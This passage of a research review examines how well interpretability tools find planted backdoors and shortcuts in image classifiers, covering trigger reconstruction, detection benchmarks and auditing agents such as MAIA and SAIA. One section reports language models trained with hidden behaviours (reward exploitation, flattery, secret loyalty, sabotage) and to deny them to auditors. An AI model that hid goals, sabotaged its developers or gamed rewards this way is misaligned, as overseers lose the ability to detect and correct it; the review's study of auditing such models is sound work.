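Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct. Luck can't explain this result because the entrants had no list of options, so it is stronger evidence than a similar share of correct answers in the multiple-choice survey. But the entrants also had better conditions than the survey participants. They knew that every secret trigger was an everyday object, they were researchers who understood their own tools, and they could test an idea on the network before submitting it. More entrants found the spoon and the chair than the other two triggers, even though these were the two weakest backdoors.

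An engineer would usually have a harder task. She wouldn't know which of the thousand labels was suspect, so she would have to run the search for each one and look at 10,000 images. She would also see odd features that could plausibly be triggers for labels that have no backdoor.

### Why comparing with a normal network helped

SNAFUE wrongly identified boxing gloves as the trigger for "punching bag" and a barrel as the trigger for "drum". Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so a normal network probably associates them too. SNAFUE may have correctly reported what raises the suspect label's score, but it could not distinguish planted associations from ordinary ones.

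Nicolson's TextCAVs separates them by subtraction. It is a version of the concept test TCAV that needs only a concept's name instead of pictures of it. CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same way, turns the name $c$ into a list of numbers $e(c)$. Nicolson trained a linear layer $W$ to convert such lists into the suspect network's activations. TextCAVs then calculates a label's sensitivity to the concept as TCAV does, using $W e(c)$ as the concept's direction.

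A language model supplied the concepts by listing words related to each ImageNet class. TextCAVs calculates a class's sensitivity to every concept in the suspect network and in a normal one, then ranks the concepts by the difference. Suppose the sensitivity of "punching bag" to boxing gloves is 0.50 in the suspect network and 0.48 in the normal one, while its sensitivity to potted plants is 0.30 in the suspect network and 0.02 in the normal one. Potted plants rank higher because their difference is 0.28, compared with 0.02 for boxing gloves, even though the suspect network is more sensitive to boxing gloves.

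RFLA-Gen2, the other entry that named all four triggers, also uses a normal network. If comparing with a normal network made no difference, the two entries that did so would still have had a 1 in 10 chance of taking the top two of the five places. The competition results alone are therefore weak evidence that the comparison helps, although there is good reason to expect it to.

The comparison probably worked especially well here because the two networks were similar. Casper and colleagues made the backdoored network by briefly fine-tuning an existing one. If Nicolson compared it with that original, or with one much like it, most of the differences would come from the planted backdoors. A normal network with a different design or different training data would also differ in many harmless ways, which could push the trigger down the list.

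TextCAVs also needs a word for the trigger. It took third place in the main competition, which included patch and style triggers. The judges were members of the public who saw its top five words. A word like "fork" identifies the trigger, but few words would lead someone to pick a picture of elephant skin from eight options. The method is fast for an engineer, who can type in a new concept whenever she thinks of one and measure the model's sensitivity to it without collecting any pictures.

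### Reconstructing a trigger to flag a model

Security researchers also reconstruct triggers, but usually to decide whether a network has a backdoor. For that purpose, the reconstruction only has to behave like the trigger, and nobody needs to recognise it. In *DISTIL* (2025), Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues point out that almost any network has noise-like patterns that change its output, so a search over pixels will also find a "trigger" in networks without a backdoor and raise false alarms.

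Their method has a diffusion model draw the trigger in 50 steps, starting from random noise. At each step, the suspect classifier $f$ pushes the image $x_t$ towards a target label and away from a source label. The diffusion model draws its next image around the mean

$$\tilde\mu = \mu(x_t) + \Sigma\, \nabla_{x_t} \log \frac{f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x_t)}{f(y_{\text{src}} \mid x_t)} + \lambda_1 \eta_t$$

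where $\mu(x_t)$ is the mean the model would use by itself and $\Sigma$ its covariance. The last term adds fresh random noise $\eta_t$ with a strength of $\lambda_1$. A pattern that works only if every pixel has exactly the right value won't survive the added noise, whereas a real trigger should. DISTIL accepts the final image if the network gives it the target label with at least 95% probability, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

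To decide whether the network has a backdoor, DISTIL adds the reconstructed pattern to held-out pictures of the source class and subtracts the average probability of the source label from that of the target label. If the network gives stop signs with the pattern an average probability of 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop", the score is 0.85. In a normal network, a pattern that works by itself should have less effect on real pictures. The probabilities might be 0.30 for "speed limit" and 0.50 for "stop", for a score of $-0.20$. The network's overall score is the highest over all pairs of labels. Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free because the reconstruction needs no pictures, but the scoring step uses some.

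A thousand labels make 999,000 ordered pairs, far too many to try. A faster version tests each target label with only the source label whose pictures the network represents most differently from the target's. It needs a thousand reconstructions and was nearly as accurate in most of the tests.

### How well DISTIL flags backdoored networks

On BackdoorBench, the public collection of backdoored networks, DISTIL correctly classified 88.5% of networks as backdoored or normal. The collection has only one normal network for each design, so Mirzaei and colleagues added 100 more to measure false alarms properly. They also used networks from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, which released its models in rounds of increasing difficulty. The next table gives the percentage of networks that DISTIL and its two closest competitors classified correctly.

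| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| TRODO | 86.2 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 61.3 |

K-Arm, an older method that reconstructs triggers pixel by pixel, outperforms DISTIL in three of the six rounds. DISTIL's average lead over K-Arm is just over one percentage point and comes entirely from the later rounds. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that these TrojAI networks mostly have patch-shaped triggers, which suit the older methods. DISTIL's advantage is larger on BackdoorBench, where many triggers are faint or differ from picture to picture.

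TRODO beats DISTIL in the first two rounds and comes close in the next three, even though it doesn't reconstruct a trigger. High accuracy at flagging networks is therefore no evidence that a method has found the trigger.

The diffusion model contributes a lot to DISTIL's accuracy. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched over pixels instead, average accuracy on the TrojAI networks was about 66%, compared with 84% for the diffusion version. Both versions used some clean pictures. Leaving out the added noise lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

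### A reconstruction that nobody has to recognise

A more direct check on DISTIL's reconstructions is whether the highest-scoring one produces the same label as the planted backdoor. On backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, it did in 72% of cases, more often than for any of the six methods Mirzaei and colleagues compared it with. In the other 28%, the highest-scoring pattern produced a different label, so it can't be a reconstruction of the planted trigger. An engineer who studied that pattern would be looking at the wrong fault, even if DISTIL had correctly flagged the network.

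Mirzaei and colleagues also used the reconstructions for repair, adding them to clean pictures with the correct labels and training the network further on these pictures. Across ten kinds of backdoor, the average success rate of the attack fell from about 90% to 8.6%, compared with about 26% for an older method called Neural Cleanse. Part of the fall may come from the extra training on clean pictures, which could weaken a backdoor without any reconstruction. Even so, the comparison suggests that DISTIL's patterns are closer than Neural Cleanse's to what the network reacts to. The patterns don't have to look like anything recognizable to help with repair. One of the ten backdoors, WaNet, slightly warps the picture, and a person could hardly name its trigger even after seeing it.

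The paper presents the reconstructions as interpretable, and its examples look much more like the real triggers than the noise that older methods produced. But its measurements cover flagging, labels and repair, not whether people could name a trigger from DISTIL's images. Casper and colleagues' survey could be used to test that. DISTIL would have to handle 1,000 labels there, but the survey's methods were all given the suspect label, and giving it to DISTIL too would reduce the search to 999 source labels.

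### What a leaderboard rewards

Competitions also distinguish between flagging a network and explaining its fault. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) set separate tasks for detecting backdoors and reverse-engineering them, and reports that participants greatly improved on strong baselines in both. TrojAI's public leaderboard, by contrast, ranks detectors by how well they flag networks. NIST, which hosts the leaderboard, lists cross-entropy and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as metrics, with AUROC applied here to whole networks. Cross-entropy penalises a detector for giving a low probability to the correct answer. If a network has a backdoor, a detector that gives this a probability of 0.9 has a loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

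Neither score depends on whether the detector can produce the trigger. A detector that returned 0.9 and a perfect picture of the trigger would get the same loss as one that returned only 0.9. NIST also cautions that the cross-entropy values indicate performance only on the specific dataset. K-Arm's fall from 91.3% in Round 0 to 61.7% in Round 11 is consistent with that caution.

Some researchers have worked on both problems. In the programme's final report, dated 23 January 2026, Reese and colleagues list a test and evaluation team from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that includes all four people who built FEUD. FEUD starts with the kind of reconstruction that backdoor detectors use, then describes and redraws the result for a human reader. The same two stages could be applied after DISTIL or K-Arm flags a network, and a survey could then measure how often people name the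 right trigger.

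## Using AI systems to read the tools' output

Casper and colleagues surveyed 100 new people for each synthesis method they tested. A developer comparing fifty versions of a method would need 5,000 people, so it would help if an AI system could read the images instead. Researchers have tried giving a model the same questions the participants were asked. They have also built agents, language models that can run code, to experiment on a suspect network and report what it relies on.

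### Giving the survey to CLIP

Casper and colleagues gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, the network that TextCAVs uses to connect words with pictures. It turned each synthetic image into a list of numbers $u$ and each of the eight options into a list $v_k$, using its image encoder for options that were pictures and its text encoder for those that were words. CLIP's confidence in option $k$ is

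$$p_k = \frac{e^{s\cos(u,\, v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{s\cos(u,\, v_j)}}$$

where $s$ is a fixed constant.

People did better than CLIP, and more consistently. Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials remain the best standard until automated judges improve.

The two scores are not directly comparable, though. The score for people is the share who chose the right option, while the score for CLIP is its confidence in that option, which depends on $s$. Suppose the cosine is 0.30 for the right option and 0.25 for each of the other seven. CLIP's confidence is then 0.95 if $s$ is 100 and 0.19 if $s$ is 10, although it ranks the right option first in both cases.

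CLIP also judged the images one at a time, and for most methods Casper and colleagues averaged its confidence over all ten. If three images clearly show a fork and get 0.95 each, while the other seven are unrecognisable and get 0.05 each, the average is 0.32, even though a person who saw all ten together would probably answer "fork". For the two methods that visualise inner units, each image shows a different unit, so they used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently.

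A judge that scored every method too low could still put them in the right order, which is all a developer needs to choose between versions. Inconsistency is a bigger problem because it can change the order. Tuning a method to raise CLIP's confidence is also risky, since the images may end up with patterns that CLIP recognises and people don't.

These results may not apply to newer models. A current multimodal model can take all ten images and all eight options in one prompt, much as the participants saw them together. Repeating the whole survey would take only 120 questions, and the human answers are available for comparison.

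### MAIA, an agent that experiments on single units

An agent can propose an explanation and test it, so it doesn't need a list of options. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces an early example, MAIA. It combines GPT-4V, a model that takes text and pictures, with a set of Python functions for experimenting on a vision network.

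MAIA's usual task is to describe what one unit of a network responds to. It often begins by retrieving the 15 ImageNet validation pictures that activate the unit most. It then writes short programs that generate new pictures or edit existing ones, and reads the resulting activations. For example, to test whether a unit responds to horns, it can add antelope horns to a picture of a horse. It can also ask a copy of GPT-4V that hasn't seen the earlier experiments to describe the pictures. The team included this to limit confirmation bias.

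To score a description, the researchers had a language model use it to write seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit strongly and seven for unrelated pictures. They did this for descriptions from MAIA, from human experts who could use MAIA's functions, and from MILAN, an older model that describes a unit from a fixed set of pictures, which gave 42 prompts per unit. For each description, another copy of the language model picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst, and the researchers measured the unit's activation on the resulting pictures.

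Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a unit responds to both trains and dogs but a description mentions only trains, the prompts that fit the description worst may include dogs, which activate the unit strongly. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and often about as well as the experts'.

The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), also describes a test similar to the planted-defect tests. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on synthetic images in which each of four dog breeds had its own background. MAIA then selected units in the last layer that responded to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier that used only these units did much better on images with scrambled backgrounds, and nearly matched a network fine-tuned on balanced data. But the researchers had asked MAIA for units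 that ignore spurious features, so it did not have to discover that the network might rely on them.

MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples, but researchers continue to use it. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name visual concepts and requires it to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### An agent that tests its own conclusions

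Li and colleagues gave their agent, SAIA, a further step: it checks its conclusion and starts again if the check fails. They tested it on their 130 assembled models, each of which scores an object lower when a chosen attribute is missing. Sixty of the models rely on the apparent age or gender of the person with the object. Half of these follow a stereotype, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the person is a woman, and the other half reverse one.

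SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It receives the name of the object and can get the model's score for any picture. Like MAIA, it can look up the highest-scoring ImageNet pictures, generate or edit others, and revise its hypotheses as it gets their scores.

Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten pictures of the object with the suspected attribute and ten without it. An image generator makes the pictures, and the model under test scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and begins another round. In one run, it first concluded that a teddy-bear detector scored bears higher in educational settings. The check showed that pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, which gave SAIA a narrower hypothesis to test.

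SAIA can take up to ten rounds of 10 to 20 minutes each but usually stops after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, so testing a tool on many models this way would be far cheaper than surveying people.

### How well the agent did

Li and colleagues' main measure is the predictiveness score, the fraction of generated pictures that score as the description predicts. They generate ten pictures that should score high if the description is right and ten that should score low. If eight of the first ten score high and nine of the other ten score low, the predictiveness is $17/20 = 0.85$. Guessing gives about 0.5.

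SAIA did better than three alternatives, whether the planted reliance was strong or weak. The first follows MILAN in describing only the highest-scoring pictures, without any experiments. The second is a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no check on its conclusion. The third runs ten such agents separately and keeps the most predictive description. SAIA's score generally rose from round to round.

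Some of that rise is unsurprising, because SAIA's own check measures almost the same thing as the final score. But the group of ten agents had a similar advantage, since Li and colleagues chose its most predictive description. SAIA's lead over this group is therefore good evidence that revising a conclusion helps more than repeated attempts.

A description can be predictive without being correct. If a bird detector relies on beaches, "birds near palm trees" might predict its scores well, because an image generator will often draw palm trees on a beach. Li and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4 the true attribute and asked which of two descriptions was closer to it. When the detector relied strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over each alternative's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie.

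This is a modest lead, particularly over the method that ran no experiments. The highest-scoring pictures for the bird detector probably already show beaches, so an agent may be able to work out much of the answer before testing anything. Preferring one description to another also doesn't show that either is right. The share of models for which an agent names the planted attribute would be easier to interpret.

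### Two attributes at once

Li and colleagues do report that share for ten extra models with two attributes each. Five of them give a full score only when both attributes are present, for example when a bench is wooden and on a beach. The other five give one when either is present.

| Model gives a full score for | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes together | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
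| Both attributes together | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

When a model gives high scores only to images with two attributes together, SAIA's check can reveal that a conclusion is incomplete. For example, if SAIA has concluded only that the model scores wooden benches highly, some of the wooden benches in its test images will be in a park or a city and score low.

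Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the other five models because it stopped after finding one attribute. That could explain one of the failures, but in three cases SAIA found neither attribute. A more likely reason is that changing one thing at a time doesn't work on these models. For example, if an image shows a wooden bench on a beach and the agent changes the wood to metal, the score stays high because of the beach. If it moves the bench to a city instead, the score stays high because of the wood. After both tests, the agent would have reason to dismiss both attributes. It would have to change both at once to see the score fall.

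### What the image generator leaves out

An agent's conclusions depend on which pictures its generator draws. When SAIA asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always drew a man. If every test picture shows a man, the agent can't tell from the scores that a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man.

Li and colleagues tested this by controlling how often the generator drew a man. SAIA found the tie detector's reliance on men at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. In another test, they replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty ones, so those pictures were unrelated to the experiment. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials. An agent can recover from an obvious failure like this more easily than from one in which neither it nor the generator ever varies some attribute.

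The team also used SAIA on two ordinary networks and checked its conclusions on real photographs. The object detector YOLOv8 gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 in photographs that fitted SAIA's description, which mentioned crosswalks, and 0.07 in photographs that didn't. CLIP's scores for teachers differed much less, at 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without. Nobody planted these dependencies, so SAIA's conclusions can't be compared with a known answer. The pedestrians on crosswalks may have scored higher because they were larger or easier to see.

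### What an agent's success shows

SAIA receives only the scores that a model gives to pictures. It would work equally well on a network whose weights were secret, so its success isn't evidence that examining a network's internals helps.

SAIA's prompt also narrows the search. It lists kinds of bias to consider, including settings, demographics and lighting, and gives two example answers: a dog classifier that scores white dogs higher and a surfboard classifier that scores beach scenes higher. White objects and beaches are both among the planted attributes. The language model may also guess some answers from the object's name, such as flowers for a vase. SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the models that reverse a stereotype, which suggests that such guesses help. To measure how much, an experimenter could ask the same language model to name the attribute without letting it query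 the model being tested.

Querying would probably work less well on a backdoor whose trigger has nothing to do with the label. For the network that labels anything with a smiley emoji as "bullfrog", the highest-scoring ImageNet pictures would mostly show real bullfrogs. An agent could vary the pond, the lighting and the colour of the frog for a long time without trying an emoji. Feature synthesis might help because it uses the network's gradients to search for a patch.

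An experimenter could measure that help by running the same agent on Casper and colleagues' network with and without synthetic images. If the agent named three of the twelve triggers by only querying the network, and eight when it also had the images, the tool would have contributed five. A third run, using images synthesised from a network without planted triggers, would show whether the extra pictures merely prompted better guesses.

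### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers have made this comparison for language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which three of four human teams found a model's planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* itself contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers also trained these models not to confess.

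An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised that share to 58.0%.

Tools that use a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can name, helped little overall. In one case they revealed features about competitive programming in a model that faked solutions to coding problems, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the behaviour.

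Measuring false alarms requires a separate test with normal models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

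## How a testbed can mislead, and how to check it

A score on planted defects is useful only if it predicts how well a tool will find faults that nobody planted. A tool may pass because planted defects are unusually easy to find, or fail because of how the experimenter ran or scored the test.

### What passing and failing show

Denain and Steinhardt made their tests easy on purpose, so they give little credit for passing and treat a failure as strong evidence against a tool. Casper and colleagues, however, are unsure whether failing their own benchmark is strong evidence that a tool has no value.

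How strongly a failure counts against a tool depends on how often useful tools fail the test. Suppose 95% of useful tools pass an easy test, and so do 60% of useless ones. Passing multiplies the odds that a tool is useful by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while failing divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A failure is then much stronger evidence than a pass, which is the asymmetry Denain and Steinhardt have in mind. But suppose a quirk of the test makes 40% of useful tools fail, compared with 60% of useless ones. Passing now multiplies the odds by 1.5 and failing divides them by 1.5, so a failure is no stronger evidence than a pass.

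The 50 photographs in Denain and Steinhardt's detection test probably showed none of the missing classes, so a tool's failure to detect a network with a missing class is weak evidence against the tool. The localisation test is fairer because it uses photographs of the missing class. Most tools did no better than chance on it, and the case against them on missing classes rests on that result.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons for their doubt. They planted only twelve triggers of three types, and the results may depend on details of the survey, such as its multiple-choice questions. These are good reasons not to dismiss a tool that fails. A method that can only draw patches will fail on styles, but it may still be good at revealing forks. They also note that planted triggers tend to be strongly learned, which may make them much easier to find than real faults. A tool that passes may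 therefore still miss real faults, and a failure counts more heavily against the tool.

A tool's failure is therefore strong evidence only about the kind of defect tested, and only if the network had learned the defect and the tool had a fair chance to reveal it.

### How strong a planted association is

For the claim that networks learn triggers especially strongly, Casper and colleagues cite *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). This work defines the strength of a feature by what happens when the training set contains one more example of it. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average margin on pictures with the feature, after training on exactly $k$ other pictures that have it. The margin measures how clearly the network prefers the picture's training label. The strength is

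$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10 and changed their labels to a single class. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, so the number of red squares in each half varied by chance. The more squares a network had trained on, the higher its margin on other pictures with the square, while its margin on clean pictures did not change.

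They assume that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data among features that occur equally often. They argue that a trigger has almost no effect without poisoned examples and a large effect with all of them, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. This is true of the trigger, but it doesn't show that every natural feature is weaker. Their own example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, since each additional picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed.

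They checked the assumption in eight settings, with 1.5% to 10% of the pictures poisoned. In seven, the estimated strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUROC was 0.61 because adding more poisoned pictures to half the data no longer changed the network's output. Presumably the network had already learned the trigger. Using random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 0.99.

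This check compares poisoned pictures with clean ones, so it can't rule out an even stronger natural feature. Better evidence comes from a search, run without knowledge of the trigger, for groups of training pictures that strongly reinforce one another. Its scores distinguished the poisoned pictures with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.96, so the backdoor was at least among the strongest features in these sets of small pictures.

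Some planted defects are weaker. The four everyday objects in Casper and colleagues' survey worked as triggers on only 31% to 43% of pictures, yet people recognised several of them more easily than the much stronger style triggers. An experimenter could plant the same trigger at several strengths and measure how often a tool reveals it at each. If a tool reveals a trigger that changes 95% of predictions but not one that changes 20%, its score on strong triggers is a poor guide to how well it finds faults that only occasionally change a prediction.

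### Backdoors that nobody planted

A backdoor can also look like an ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on unaltered ImageNet data predict "tennis ball". They conclude that no method can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

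Whether the tennis ball is a fault depends on what the network is for. If the network is meant to list anything visible, its answer is right, but if it is meant to name the main subject, a small ball in the corner should not decide the answer. An interpretability tool can show that the ball affects the answer, but a person has to decide whether that is a fault.

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for backdoors in 54 normally trained image and text models from trusted sources. For each of 20 known types of planted backdoor, they used optimisation to look for triggers of the same form. They found 315 backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a standard VGG-16, a patch covering 0.9% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels, made it give one chosen label to 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images.

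These backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Many triggers also worked on networks with other designs, and they were usually still fairly effective after retraining with different settings. But the network's design matters too. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on a vision transformer. Those found on the transformer showed features of the target class, and one of them worked on 80% of pictures with the transformer and 72% with the ResNet.

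Detectors designed for planted backdoors did badly on these unplanted triggers. One of them, STRIP, blends a suspicious picture with many clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it usually does when the picture contains a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues set it to reject 1% of clean pictures and tried it on 20 ImageNet networks. For patch-like triggers that worked on any picture, it caught more than 80% of the trigger pictures on only four networks. For triggers based on the network's internal features, it protected none of the networks. Tao and colleagues explain that unplanted triggers exploit features the network also uses for clean pictures, so blending in clean pictures hides them.

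This is direct evidence that success on planted defects may not carry over to natural ones. But it concerns security detectors, and an optimiser constructed these natural triggers. An attacker could print one on a sticker, but ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain it. A hospital's tag is a different kind of fault because it affects pictures nobody has tampered with.

Unplanted backdoors can also make a testbed score a tool too low. If a synthesis tool returns a patch that reliably makes the classifier output "bullfrog" but looks nothing like the planted emoji, the tool gets no credit for finding a real weakness. The experimenter should test each suggestion that doesn't match a planted trigger on new pictures before counting it as an error. If three of a tool's ten suggestions match planted triggers and four others also work, the tool has found three planted defects, but seven of its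 suggestions are correct.

### Finding faults in ordinary models

The best-known fault that heat maps have exposed in an ordinary image classifier involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both were trained on the same public collection of 9,963 pictures, and both were very accurate on horses. The team explained the classifiers' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a label's score back through the model and divides it among the pixels.

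The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction and left the network's almost unchanged. When the team added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These tests are more convincing than the heat map alone because they show that the tag affected the answer.

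Lapuschkin and colleagues then automated part of the search with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heat maps for many pictures and groups similar maps so that a person can examine each group. It sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four groups. The heat maps highlighted the tag in two groups, the horse and rider in another, and hurdles and other riding equipment in the fourth.

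SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the team had padded the edges of non-square ones, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. People had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. A testbed that shows people only a few heat maps at a time could therefore underestimate what the same maps reveal when grouped and viewed together.

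Layer-wise relevance propagation was also one of the ten attribution tools that, on average, did no better than an edge detector when Casper and colleagues tested them on pasted patches. This supports their view that a tool may fail their benchmark and still be useful. But the two cases aren't closely comparable, because the classifiers were different and a tag that always sits in the same corner is probably easier to notice than a patch in a random place.

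SNAFUE has revealed both planted triggers and natural faults, such as the picture of a cat that makes a network label an envelope a "carton". Casper and colleagues also ran it on the nine cases they knew of in which earlier researchers had fooled an ImageNet network by pasting one natural picture onto another. It found pictures that fooled the network in all nine cases, and in most cases they resembled those in the earlier work. Nobody had planted these faults, but the earlier work provided answers to compare with. The test was still easier than an audit, because the researchers gave SNAFUE both the class to attack and the wrong label to aim for.

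SNAFUE found some faults that most testbeds lack. Casper and colleagues attribute the cat and the envelope to biased training data, which a planted shortcut can imitate. But they think other mistakes, such as treating parallel lines like spatulas and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs, come from how the network happened to represent the pictures. Changing labels or adding tags to training images doesn't reproduce this kind of fault, so a tool's high score on defects planted this way gives little reason to expect that it will find such faults.

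More recently, the 2026 study of visual concept ranking on chest X-rays found that a model relied on pacemaker wires and monitor leads. Such findings show that tools can be useful outside a testbed, but not how often they fail, because the total number of natural faults is unknown. Planted defects are less realistic, but they let an experimenter count how many a tool misses.

### Design faults that change the score

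A paper that reports only a tool's score doesn't show how well an engineer could have done without the tool. A fair baseline uses the same models and data as the tool. For example, if the tool compares a suspect network with reference models, the baseline can compare their predicted labels. A tool that highlights pixels should at least outperform an edge detector.

A testbed can also mislead when developers tune a tool on triggers they already know. Casper and colleagues, for example, gave TABOR different settings for style triggers. For triggers that work on only one class, most of the synthesis methods used photographs of that class, such as wallets for the green star. An engineer with an unexamined network would know neither the type of trigger nor the class it works on.

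Trying many versions also inflates the best score. With twelve triggers, the difference between two methods' average scores can easily have a standard error of 10 percentage points, or about 7 points for each method if their errors are independent. If a developer tries ten equally good versions, the highest-scoring one will look about 11 points better than it is. Secret triggers prevent this only until the experimenter reveals them. The four from the 2024 competition are now public, so the next competition needs new ones.

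When a testbed has only a few networks per defect, a tool's true detection rate remains uncertain. Caricatures detected all six of Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored networks. A tool that detects a share $p$ of such networks would catch all six with probability $p^6$, which exceeds 5% for any $p$ above 0.61, so the true rate could be well below 100%. By the same 5% threshold, a tool that missed all three networks with a deleted class might still detect up to 63% of such networks. To show that the rate is below 10%, an experimenter would need 29 misses in a row.

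Using only one image distance can hide how fragile a result is, as with Guided Backpropagation on backdoors. The choice of distance can matter even for a stark defect. For the earliest layer Denain and Steinhardt tested, caricatures detected the network trained on stylised images when the distance was computed with AlexNet, but not with VGG or SqueezeNet. Without results for a second distance, readers can't tell whether a difference between two tools depends on the distance used.

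With multiple-choice questions, people can answer correctly without recognising the trigger. If an image reveals just enough to rule out six of eight options, people who guess between the other two will be right 50% of the time, which is higher than the average for any single synthesis method. Casper and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing wrong options that resembled the trigger, but asking people to name the trigger in their own words would avoid the problem.

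Finally, a test needs normal networks that weren't used to set the threshold. The twelve reference models can't be used to measure the false alarm rate of Denain and Steinhardt's rule, because one of the twelve always has the highest score, whatever the tool does. New normal networks can, but it takes 59 of them without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%. They should also come from the same source as the defective networks, which means the same research groups for the ten that Denain and Steinhardt downloaded.

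### Limits that theory sets

A better testbed can't remove every limit on attribution tools. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

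A network with a single input pixel shows the difficulty. The pixel's brightness is 0 in the black baseline and 0.8 in the picture. Over that range, network A's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.4, while network B's rises from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.6, then falls to 0.4. The pixel's attribution is 0.4 in both networks, by completeness, but making the pixel slightly brighter would raise A's score and lower B's. The attribution can also be zero when the network is sensitive to the pixel, as happens if the score starts at 0.4, dips to 0.2 and returns to 0.4.

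The theorem concerns a user who must choose between two possible behaviours near a given picture, such as "the tag has no effect" and "the tag has an effect", using only the attribution. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of recognising that there is none, each for the least favourable network. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

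Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its value in the picture, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

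The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove that attributions mislead on typical trained networks. The team also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed which features affected the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, and the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did too on images. But in the image tests each feature was a single pixel, which the team typically changed by up to 10% of its range. One pixel rarely affects the output much, so this is weak evidence about how attributions perform on a tag that covers hundreds of pixels.

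The theorem also doesn't contradict the result that Integrated Gradients detected all four networks trained with overlaid class numbers, because Denain and Steinhardt had information that the user in the theorem doesn't have. They had reference models trained in the same way.

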